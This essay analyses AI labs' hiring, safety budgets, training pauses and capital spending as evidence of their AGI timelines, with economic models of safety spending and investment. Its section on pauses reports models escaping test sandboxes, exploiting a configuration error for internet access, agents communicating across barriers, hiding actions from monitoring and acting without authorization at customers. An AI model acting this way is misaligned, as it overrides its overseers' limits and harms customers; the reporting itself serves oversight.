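Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic's staff then roughly tripled in 2024 and has since grown about 2.7-fold a year, to 5,300 in September 2026. Percentage growth has slowed a little, but Anthropic now adds about 200 people a month, compared with fewer than 20 in 2023. Revenue has grown faster than staff. It was more than $6.6 million per employee over twelve months, according to the prospectus as quoted by Thezvi. Annualized revenue per employee rose from about $1 million at the end of 2024 to about $13 million in September 2026.

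A company that expects AI to do its research by 2028 can still hire in 2026. An experienced researcher who starts in November has 16 months before OpenAI's date, and by the pay test, a good one can repay a year's salary in a year. Many of the new employees sell to customers, run data centers or work on safety, and fast revenue growth would require more of them on any timeline.

Hiring of new graduates is a better test of whether a lab believes its timeline. Suppose a graduate needs two years of training to be worth their pay. If they join in the summer of 2027, the company starts to recover its costs in the summer of 2029, after both OpenAI's target and the midpoint of Amodei's forecast. A lab confident of those dates would hire few graduates for research, even while it competed for experienced researchers and hired more salespeople. If it kept hiring graduates in large numbers, it would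 either be expecting people to still do much of the research or be treating the first two years as useful work because AI tools had made beginners productive so quickly.

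## Safety budgets, pledges and pauses

Hiring and pay are mostly evidence of how soon a company expects AI to do its research, while safety spending is also evidence of whether its leaders believe their own warnings. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers are careless, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*.

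A company that believes this should spend more on safety as its forecast date for powerful AI gets closer. If a lab thinks it needs 2,000 researcher-years of safety work before it can build such a system responsibly, it needs 200 people with ten years left but 1,000 with two years left, which would be about a fifth of Anthropic's staff.

Chips and researchers pay for themselves commercially, but research on controlling systems that nobody sells yet brings in little money, so spending on it is harder to explain without sincere concern. Safety spending is therefore a test of sincerity for Amodei and Altman, who have both warned about the dangers of powerful AI, but not for a leader who expects it soon and thinks it will be safe. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will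 come if public benefit "becomes costly".

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the most specific safety pledge of any lab in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new alignment effort. The company wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that it had no way to control such a system. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to solve the main technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that work.

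That is a smaller promise than 20% of OpenAI's compute, because the base was fixed in July 2023 while the company kept growing. If the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI found through 2025 had held for three years, OpenAI would have had 64 times as much compute by July 2026, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 0.3% of the total. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

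It was also unclear when the team would get the computing power. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team. One said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth.

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%. Managers routinely refused its requests for chips beyond its quarterly budget. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for compute. Five of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman was reinstated, and Sutskever stopped working at the company. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

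These accounts show that OpenAI broke its promise if the promise meant 20% every year. If it meant 5% a year, they don't show whether OpenAI kept it, because nobody told Kahn what share the team received. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver it. But in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left, it disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. OpenAI had said that other teams would also contribute to the effort, so it could still have given the compute to them. It did not respond to Kahn's questions.

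The team's 25 people were about 3% of OpenAI's staff at the end of 2023. With so few people, the pledge was mainly about chips, which the team failed to get. OpenAI could have made the pledge more credible by stating it in chip-hours and reporting the total every year.

The original deadline also fits badly with OpenAI's current plans. The company meant to solve the core problems of alignment by July 2027, with an automated researcher doing much of the work. It now aims to have such a researcher by March 2028, eight months after that deadline.

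### One week at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since Claude can also do safety research.

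Anthropic's safety work used about $400 million of compute in the third quarter, or 4% of its $10 billion compute bill, if two-thirds of that bill went to research and internal use and all of that counts as research and development. That is a rate of $1.6 billion a year. The estimate is rough because it applies one week's safety share to the whole quarter and leaves out salaries.

A single measurement can't show whether safety's share of compute spending is rising as powerful AI gets closer, which is what the test requires. The amount spent on safety compute has almost certainly risen, because total compute spending nearly quadrupled in a year. Even if safety's share had halved, the amount would still have nearly doubled.

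Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect these numbers to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor measures like these, with about the same access to data and systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Until they do, the 6% depends on Anthropic's own decisions about what to count.

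No comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, and no lab appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals and reports whether the company met them. In April 2026, for example, it marked as complete the goals of choosing and starting two ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. The list shows that work is happening but gives little idea of how much, and Anthropic redacts parts of the public version. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an independent scorecard, mainly grades companies on their practices and disclosures, so it doesn't supply the missing figures either.

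Outside inspectors can find problems that a budget figure would not reveal and that a lab might miss even if it spent more on safety. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety group, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

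The companies' charitable funds are far larger than any known safety budget. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and the pledges by its founders and employees total roughly 20% of its shares, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Together with the company's match of employee pledges, they are worth about $260 billion at the listing price. But none of this money is reserved for making AI safe. Anthropic's examples of uses for its fund are donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could likewise spend its wealth on many things besides safety. These funds also don't require the companies to give up any sales, since a stake in an AI company is worth most if the company succeeds commercially.

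### Safety work that also helps to sell the product

When Anthropic announced the fund, it said that safety and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) stays in the company because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". This overlap makes any safety budget hard to interpret. Teaching a model to follow its user's intentions is alignment research, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Stopping agents from breaking into other companies' computers protects the public and reduces the lab's risk of lawsuits.

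The amount a company gives up for safety is therefore better evidence than the amount it spends. If a project costs $100 million and adds $80 million to the product's value, the company has given up $20 million for safety. If it adds $120 million, the company would have done it anyway. By this measure, some of Anthropic's $1.6 billion is not a sacrifice, and nobody outside the company can say how much.

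In their response to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman shifted the emphasis toward safety work that overlaps with products, writing that safety required a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. There is a reasonable case for this shift, since researchers learn more from systems they can test. But a company has to test its models before selling them anyway, so moving the safety budget toward such testing makes it weaker evidence of concern about superintelligence.

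Refusing sales is easier to interpret. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly decisions, which includes strict filters on biology questions, delaying the Mythos model, not selling to companies based in China, and supporting SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Amodei pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. thezvi thinks the decisions did come at substantial cost, though in several cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

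Filters also burden customers. According to Davis, Anthropic admits in its public benefit report that safeguards against attackers can block legitimate researchers, and that its program for verifying such users can take days or weeks to review an application. When a researcher gives up and uses a competitor's model, Anthropic loses revenue, and that loss doesn't appear in any safety budget.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

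A lab that stops training loses time, which may be worth more to it than money. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after their models broke out of test environments.

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety. Axios reported that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it held back its largest planned run until August 28.

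OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, and they found ways to reach the live internet and communicate with one another across barriers. After fixing the flaws and barring internet access, OpenAI resumed work on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

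Together the two pauses took 25 days, about 4% of the time between mid-August 2026 and the end of March 2028. OpenAI did not lose all of that time, because other models took up most of the chips freed from Astra in August. The net reduction in compute use was only about 9% of what the Astra-class models had been using. Compute seems to have cost OpenAI roughly $16 billion in the third quarter, so leaving every chip idle for the 11 days in September would have wasted about $1.9 billion. The real cost was much lower because ChatGPT kept running.

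Losing the agents may have hurt more, since in August they were working about three times as many hours as OpenAI's research staff. Researchers could still use weaker models but went without the best ones for 11 days.

Shelving a finished product costs more than either pause if customers go elsewhere. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within users' limits in internal tests. At the time, OpenAI was cutting prices to win business customers from Anthropic. About a month later, thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model and would keep its lead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. If OpenAI went straight to 6.2, it gave up all the sales it would have made from 6.1.

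OpenAI also had selfish reasons for all three decisions. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and it could lose a customer and face lawsuits if a model exceeds its limits on that customer's computers. An ordinary software company would delay a product with a fault like that. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes near-term hacking by its own models seriously, but weaker evidence about how much it would give up to prevent a catastrophe years away.

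Anthropic's pause received less attention. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also transferred about 150 engineers as part of the response, a little under 3% of its September staff. If each costs $1 million a year in pay and stock, together they cost $150 million a year, about a tenth of the estimated spending on safety compute. The pause doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic much, judging by the faster progress METR found in November.

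By December, then, the training that OpenAI had paused had been running for two months.

### Whether to slow down alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more capable models. Earlier versions committed the company to stop if it couldn't provide them, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the same month, Amodei told Patel that the odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years were about even. This counts against Anthropic on the test of sincerity, because it weakened its commitment as the date it forecast approached.

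In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for outside evaluators inside the labs, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment. The prospectus keeps to the same position. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept the evaluators but thinks slowing down is no good unless the whole industry does it.

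The company's reason is that pausing alone would let someone less careful take the lead. According to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic commented after the industry's September accord with the White House that "you can't do safety from second place". Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, told Gilson (2026) that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each lab reasons that it should stay in the race because the technology will arrive even if that lab slows down, and because it may be safer than its rivals.

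Whether that reasoning holds depends on how much more dangerous the rivals are. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a rival builds powerful AI first, 5% if Anthropic does, and 3% if Anthropic pauses to improve its safeguards and still gets there first. If Anthropic doesn't pause and has even odds of being first, the overall risk is 7.5%. If pausing lowers its odds to 40%, the risk falls slightly, to 7.2%, but if it lowers them to 30%, the risk rises to 7.9%. In this example, a unilateral pause lowers the risk only if Anthropic's odds stay above about 36%.

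If the rival is nearly as careful, with a 6% chance of catastrophe, the pause helps as long as Anthropic's chance of being first stays above 17%. So a company that refuses to pause on its own must think either that its rivals are much less careful or that even a short pause would make it lose the race. The lead condition in Anthropic's new policy makes sense in this model, because a company that is well ahead can pause without losing much of its chance of being first.

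Critics can use the same condition against Anthropic. If it has the best model and the highest revenue, it is better placed to slow down than anyone else. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in two months without waiting for a rival to do so. Calvin's list also includes deals for $500 billion of compute, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and the 26% of AI development work that Claude now "leads". He thinks a company that wanted the industry to slow down would not be doing all of this.

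Anthropic can answer that those two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days, while a slowdown meant to let safety research catch up might last a year or more. A lab that stopped growing for a year like the last one would fall far behind. Anthropic can also say that buying compute keeps it able to influence the other labs. But a company that never intended to slow down could give both answers, and it would give up nothing by calling for a joint slowdown that never happened.

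A conditional promise would be more convincing. Anthropic could publish exactly how much it would cut its training compute if OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI made the same cut, and let the embedded evaluators check. Anthropic would avoid the risk of pausing alone, and any company that declined to sign would at least have to explain why.

### How much society should spend

A company may spend a sensible amount on safety for itself but far too little for everyone else. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what the United States as a whole should spend. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the country gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk.

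In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. There is a single chance of extinction at the end of a fixed period. In the main case the period is ten years and the risk is 1%. Half of that risk can be removed at most, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model leaves out the welfare of future generations. When spending is small, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, is approximately

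s ≈ W − 1/(ξT),

where W is what people would pay to remove the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP, ξ is the share of that risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years. Ten years from now, the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old will be worth about 120 times a year's consumption, so W is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6. The second term is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2. The formula gives 40% of GDP, which is too large for the approximation to be valid, and solving the model exactly gives 15.8%.

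| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
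| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

If the danger is five years away instead of 20, annual spending rises by two-thirds, which supports the idea that companies with short timelines should spend more. Most of that increase comes from shortening the timeline from 20 years to ten.

The estimates are sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. Jones ran the model 10 million times with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of other values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The weakest assumption is how effective the spending would be, since there is no data on how much a trillion dollars would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. Jones's risk figures are low for the field, though. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk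 was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

He told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Anthropic's safety compute, at roughly $1.6 billion, is about half a percent of that. Its entire compute bill, at the third-quarter rate for a full year, would cover about 13%. The shares that the company, its founders and its staff have set aside for charity, worth about $260 billion at the listing price, would cover ten months.

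A company's small safety budget doesn't prove that its leaders think the risk is small. Suppose there is a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy a company worth $1.5 trillion and kill all 340 million Americans, and that safety work could halve that risk. The reduction would be worth $7.5 billion to shareholders. At $10 million a life, it would be worth about $17 trillion to Americans, more than 2,000 times as much. A company that considers only its shareholders will ignore nearly all of the benefit, however worried its researchers are.

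Anthropic claims to consider more than its shareholders, and Hubinger's estimate of the risk is 10%, ten times higher. That raises the amount shareholders have at stake to $75 billion. At the current rate, spending on safety compute would total less than $4 billion by early 2029, the midpoint of Amodei's forecast. If Anthropic's leaders agree with Hubinger, they must think either that more money would achieve little, perhaps because good projects or people are scarce, or that most of the danger comes from other companies' models.

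Jones wonders whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to fund safety research. At the third quarter's rate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft together make about $920 billion a year in capital investments, including buildings. A tax that raised $310 billion from them would take about a third of that total.

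## What economists and investors infer from AI investment

Jones's tax would fall largely on Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Other economists have tried to infer from these companies' capital spending what their managers must expect from AI to spend so much. Interest rates and share prices also provide evidence of what lenders and shareholders expect.

### Working backward from capital spending

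Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania and her co-author at the investment firm Point72, published their estimate in June 2026. Their capital spending figures, in billions of dollars, come from company accounts through 2025 and mostly from managers' forecasts for 2026. No company had given a number for 2027, so the Wachters estimated that column themselves.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast | 2027, estimate | Productivity multiple implied |
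|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 | 2.0 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 | 3.6 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 | 2.5 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 | 6.1 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | 2.7 |

The total for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with roughly 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s.

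The last column follows from the condition that the last dollar a company invests must at least break even. The Wachters assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors want a 15% return, so each dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year before depreciation. In their model, the amount of equipment companies want is proportional to the AI sector's productivity, meaning how much the sector can produce with given resources. If productivity suddenly becomes m times as high, companies buy equipment until they own m times as much.

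Before the boom, spending of $155 billion a year just replaced the 25% that wore out, so the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion in total. In the first year they replace what wore out and buy the extra equipment, and in the other three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock:

2,452 = 155 + 620 × (m − 1) + 3 × 155 × m

The solution is m = 2.7. A smaller jump in productivity would mean that the companies were losing money on their last purchases.

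Much of that result depends on spending that had not yet happened when the Wachters wrote. Applying the same method to only 2024 and 2025, when the five companies spent $607 billion, gives an m of 1.4. Adding the 2026 forecasts raises it to 2.0, and the 2027 estimate accounts for the rest. The 2026 forecasts have held up, since Alphabet and Meta have raised the midpoints of their plans by a combined $25 billion. The 2027 estimate, which is 44% of the four-year total, is still a guess. The Wachters also try a lower depreciation rate of 15% a year, because buildings last longer than chips, and m falls to 2.2.

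The method also assumes that managers are right on average, but the Wachters give two reasons they might not be. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as in the 1990s, when companies laid too much fiber-optic cable. Or each company may be investing as though it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. The company figures in the table allow for the second possibility by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Even then, productivity would have to double to justify Amazon's spending. Zuckerberg's argument that being late is worse than overspending is a third reason to spend more than expected profits justify, and the method would wrongly count that extra spending as optimism.

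A 2.7-fold jump is far less than AGI would imply. It would raise the AI sector's share of US output from about 3% to 8% and add about five percentage points to GDP in total by 2030. The Wachters compare this with Amodei's "country of geniuses", which they interpret as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. That would multiply the AI sector's output another 22 times, equivalent to about three more such jumps. By their method, the five companies' spending through 2027 makes sense only if AI becomes a very good technology business, and Amodei's forecast would justify far more spending.

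### The chance of further jumps

The headline range of 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030 comes from assuming zero, one or two more 2.7-fold jumps, one possible in 2029 and the other in 2030. The Wachters give each jump a 50% chance because that represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they used no investment figures to set it. The table keeps their growth estimates for each outcome and changes only that chance.

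| Chance of a jump in each year | No further jump (+5 points) | One (+20 points) | Two (+58 points) | Average extra growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 points |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 9 |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 12 |
| 50% (the Wachters) | 25% | 50% | 25% | 26 |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 44 |

The investment data support only the top row, and the rest depends on what one already believes about AI. The Wachters support their choice with forecasts from the website Metaculus and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Both sources are reasonable, but they are far apart. The median Metaculus date for AGI was about 2028, while the researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, or about 3% a year between those dates. Another 2.7-fold jump is a much lower bar than outperforming people at every task, so 3% is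 probably too low for this purpose.

For the years after 2030, the Wachters set the yearly chance of a jump at 4%, which they derive from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1% of its price. If investors want a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and the model attributes all of that growth to AI. If investors would accept a 7% return, the chance falls to about 3.5%. The estimate therefore reflects stock-market sentiment in one month and an assumption about what return investors want.

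### What a believer in full automation would spend

Epoch AI's GATE model assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task, and calculates how much the world should invest to get there. In the model, AI does more tasks as compute grows, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth a great deal.

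With its standard settings, the model in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) immediately allocates 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, a result the paper calls unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) gives a figure of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. The five companies spent $381 billion on capex that year, about 1/65 of that amount.

Potlogea and Ho then assumed that AI developers capture only a small part of the benefit of their research, which hardly altered the first year's investment. When they also assumed that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still some 40 times what the five companies spent. They say they can't fully explain the gap. Investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, or doubt that robots will be able to do physical work, and the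 model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

They lean toward thinking the world invests too little in AI. But the model seems a poor guide to what a private company would do, even one that fully believed in automation. *GATE* (2025), its technical paper, models the choices of a benevolent planner who spends on everyone's behalf. A planner can't go bankrupt, whereas fear of bankruptcy is Amodei's main reason for limiting his purchases. The planner also counts gains that competition would pass on to customers. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, called several of its cost assumptions controversial, including the cost of expanding quickly, which ought to stop anyone from spending $25 trillion in a year. With standard settings, the model also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

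GATE is still useful for showing that companies would want to spend several times what they do if they were confident that full automation was near and that they could keep a good share of the proceeds. Amodei expects the whole industry to spend a few trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, which is still only about a tenth of GATE's figure.

### The profit that the chips must earn

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, thinks companies are already spending as if AGI were close. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), he contrasts the probability of AGI implied by total data-center spending with the probability scientists would estimate from the state of their research. He thought the gap was growing, because spending plans had reached 100 or even 250 gigawatts while prominent researchers were giving later dates and GPT-5 had improved only a little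 on earlier models. "Nothing short of AGI will be enough" to justify the plans, he wrote. He also feared that the rush would make AGI less likely over the next ten to twenty years, because labs were hiring students out of PhD programs and putting nearly everything into one approach.

Cahn didn't calculate either probability, but we can check the spending side with the Wachters' figures. If the five companies own $1.67 trillion of AI equipment at the end of 2027 and each dollar has to earn 40 cents a year, they need about $670 billion of annual gross profit before depreciation. About $420 billion of this would replace worn-out equipment, and $250 billion would be the investors' return. Longer-lasting equipment wouldn't lower the requirement, because at 15% depreciation the companies would own about $2.3 trillion of equipment and need about $690 billion. If investors instead accepted a return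 of 8%, the requirement would fall to around $550 billion.

Ordinary growth could add $670 billion of annual gross profit in a little over three years, without AGI or any acceleration. Alphabet's cloud and advertising businesses and Meta's whole business together brought in about $37 billion more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $148 billion at an annual rate. The two companies account for 42% of the five companies' forecast capex for 2026. If the other three gained revenue in proportion to their capex, the five would add about $350 billion of revenue a year. If 60 cents of each new dollar were left after running costs, their annual gross profit would rise by $210 billion each year.

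This is the most favorable version of the reply. Some of the growth would have happened without AI. If AI accounts for only half of it, the companies need more than six years, and most of the chips they bought between 2024 and 2027 will have worn out by then. Some of the cloud revenue also comes from AI labs that are spending their investors' money. OpenAI, for example, expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. The reply therefore works only if customers outside the industry keep buying more. The best evidence that they will is Anthropic's annualized revenue, which rose by $71 billion in the first ten months of 2026.

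A reader who commented on Cahn's article estimated the potential gain across the whole economy. World output is about $110 trillion a year and wages are about $55 trillion. If AI agents well short of AGI raised output by 3% and cut the wage bill by 1%, the gain would be around $3.85 trillion a year. The five companies would need to keep 17% of it. That would be hard, because competition usually passes most of the benefit of a new technology to its users. In a Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their AI costs were over budget.

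Cahn's conclusion is much stronger for the plans he was writing about. The Wachters cite an estimate that a gigawatt of AI data center costs as much as $40 billion to build. At 40 cents on the dollar, it would have to earn $16 billion a year, close to the $10 billion to $15 billion that Amodei gave Patel as the yearly cost of a gigawatt. (The Wachters use Amodei's figure as a construction cost. If he meant a yearly cost, their estimates of total capacity are about three times too high.) A hundred gigawatts would have to earn $1.6 trillion a year, and 250 gigawatts $4 trillion, more than the entire gain in the commenter's example. Ordinary software could plausibly pay for what the five companies are buying through 2027, but probably not for 250 gigawatts.

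Later events have weakened the other half of Cahn's argument. When he wrote, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was more than $5 billion and OpenAI's more than $12 billion. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's was $81 billion and OpenAI's about $50 billion. Hassabis and Legg have since brought their forecasts forward, so scientists' estimates are now closer to the timelines the spending implies. Cahn's division of companies into cautious and reckless also partly differs from the Wachters' table. He counted Microsoft and Amazon as cautious, focused on adoption, and put Oracle and Meta among those going all in. By the Wachters' method, Amazon is the most cautious and Oracle the least, which fits his grouping, but Microsoft's spending needs a bigger jump in productivity than Meta's.

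### Interest rates as a test of timelines

Companies buy chips for many reasons, so people who lend to the US government for 30 years might provide a cleaner test of expectations about AI, since they have no stake in it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this test in an online post that later became an academic paper. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. In either case they would save less and want to borrow more, which should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

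The test is less sensitive than it sounds, even if the theory is right. Suppose the real interest rate jumps from 2% to 12% at the end of 2030 if AI transforms the economy, and otherwise stays at 2%. The table shows what a 30-year bond would yield at the end of 2026, depending on how likely lenders think the transformation is.

| Chance of transformation | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
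| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 10.7% |

The yield rises slowly as transformative AI becomes more likely, because the bond's payment is worth most to its owner if AI doesn't transform anything, and those scenarios mostly determine its price. The 30-year real yield was 2.7% in May 2026, which is consistent with a 20% chance of transformative AI if the ordinary rate is 2%, and no chance if it is 2.7%. Nobody knows the ordinary rate precisely enough to choose between these estimates. The test is still evidence that the bond market doesn't share Amodei's even odds, unless AI also affects interest rates in some other way.

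Several economists think AI could greatly speed up growth without raising safe interest rates much. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, which models many kinds of households instead of a single average one. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The Wachters' model also implies that safe rates would rise by only about half a percentage point, despite long-run growth of around 7%. Expecting to be richer pushes rates up, but growth from AI is so uncertain that people also want safe savings, which offsets most of that effect.

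Faster growth from AI could also lower interest rates by reducing government debt relative to GDP. The Wachters calculate that if AI raised growth by two percentage points for 30 years, US debt would fall from about 120% of GDP to 65% with no change in budget deficits before interest. Lenders would worry less about default and might accept yields 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower. The bond manager PIMCO expects more precautionary saving and better public finances to push rates down over the medium term.

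*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by Andrews and Farboodi, found that long-term US yields fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, investors were responding to impressive new models by expecting less growth or less danger. In July 2026 Andrews and Farboodi extended the study to 30 releases by four labs up to December 2025. Yields fell again, mainly around releases that were good news for AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast. They now suggest that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

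Similar evidence has therefore supported nearly opposite readings. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. If either a rise or a fall in yields can mean that investors expect transformative AI, the direction of the change can't show whether they do.

Even the fall in yields may depend on which releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeated the first study, measuring yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. It confirmed that they fell by about 0.1 points around the typical proprietary release, but found that they rose by about the same amount around open-weight releases. The first study implied that AI releases had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 points in total, but with open models included,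 the total was hard to distinguish from zero.

The long window is also a problem. There were fewer than 800 trading days from November 2022 to December 2025, and 31-day windows around thirty releases add up to 930. If the revised study used windows of that length, many must overlap, and most days in the period would fall near a release. That would leave few ordinary days for comparison and make it hard to separate the effects of AI news from those of inflation reports and central-bank decisions.

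### The price of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shareholders, unlike bondholders, profit directly if AI succeeds. On November 18, 2026, the company sold shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. At that price, it was worth $1.5 trillion including employees' options and restricted stock, or $1.1 trillion without them (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares closed the next day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*).

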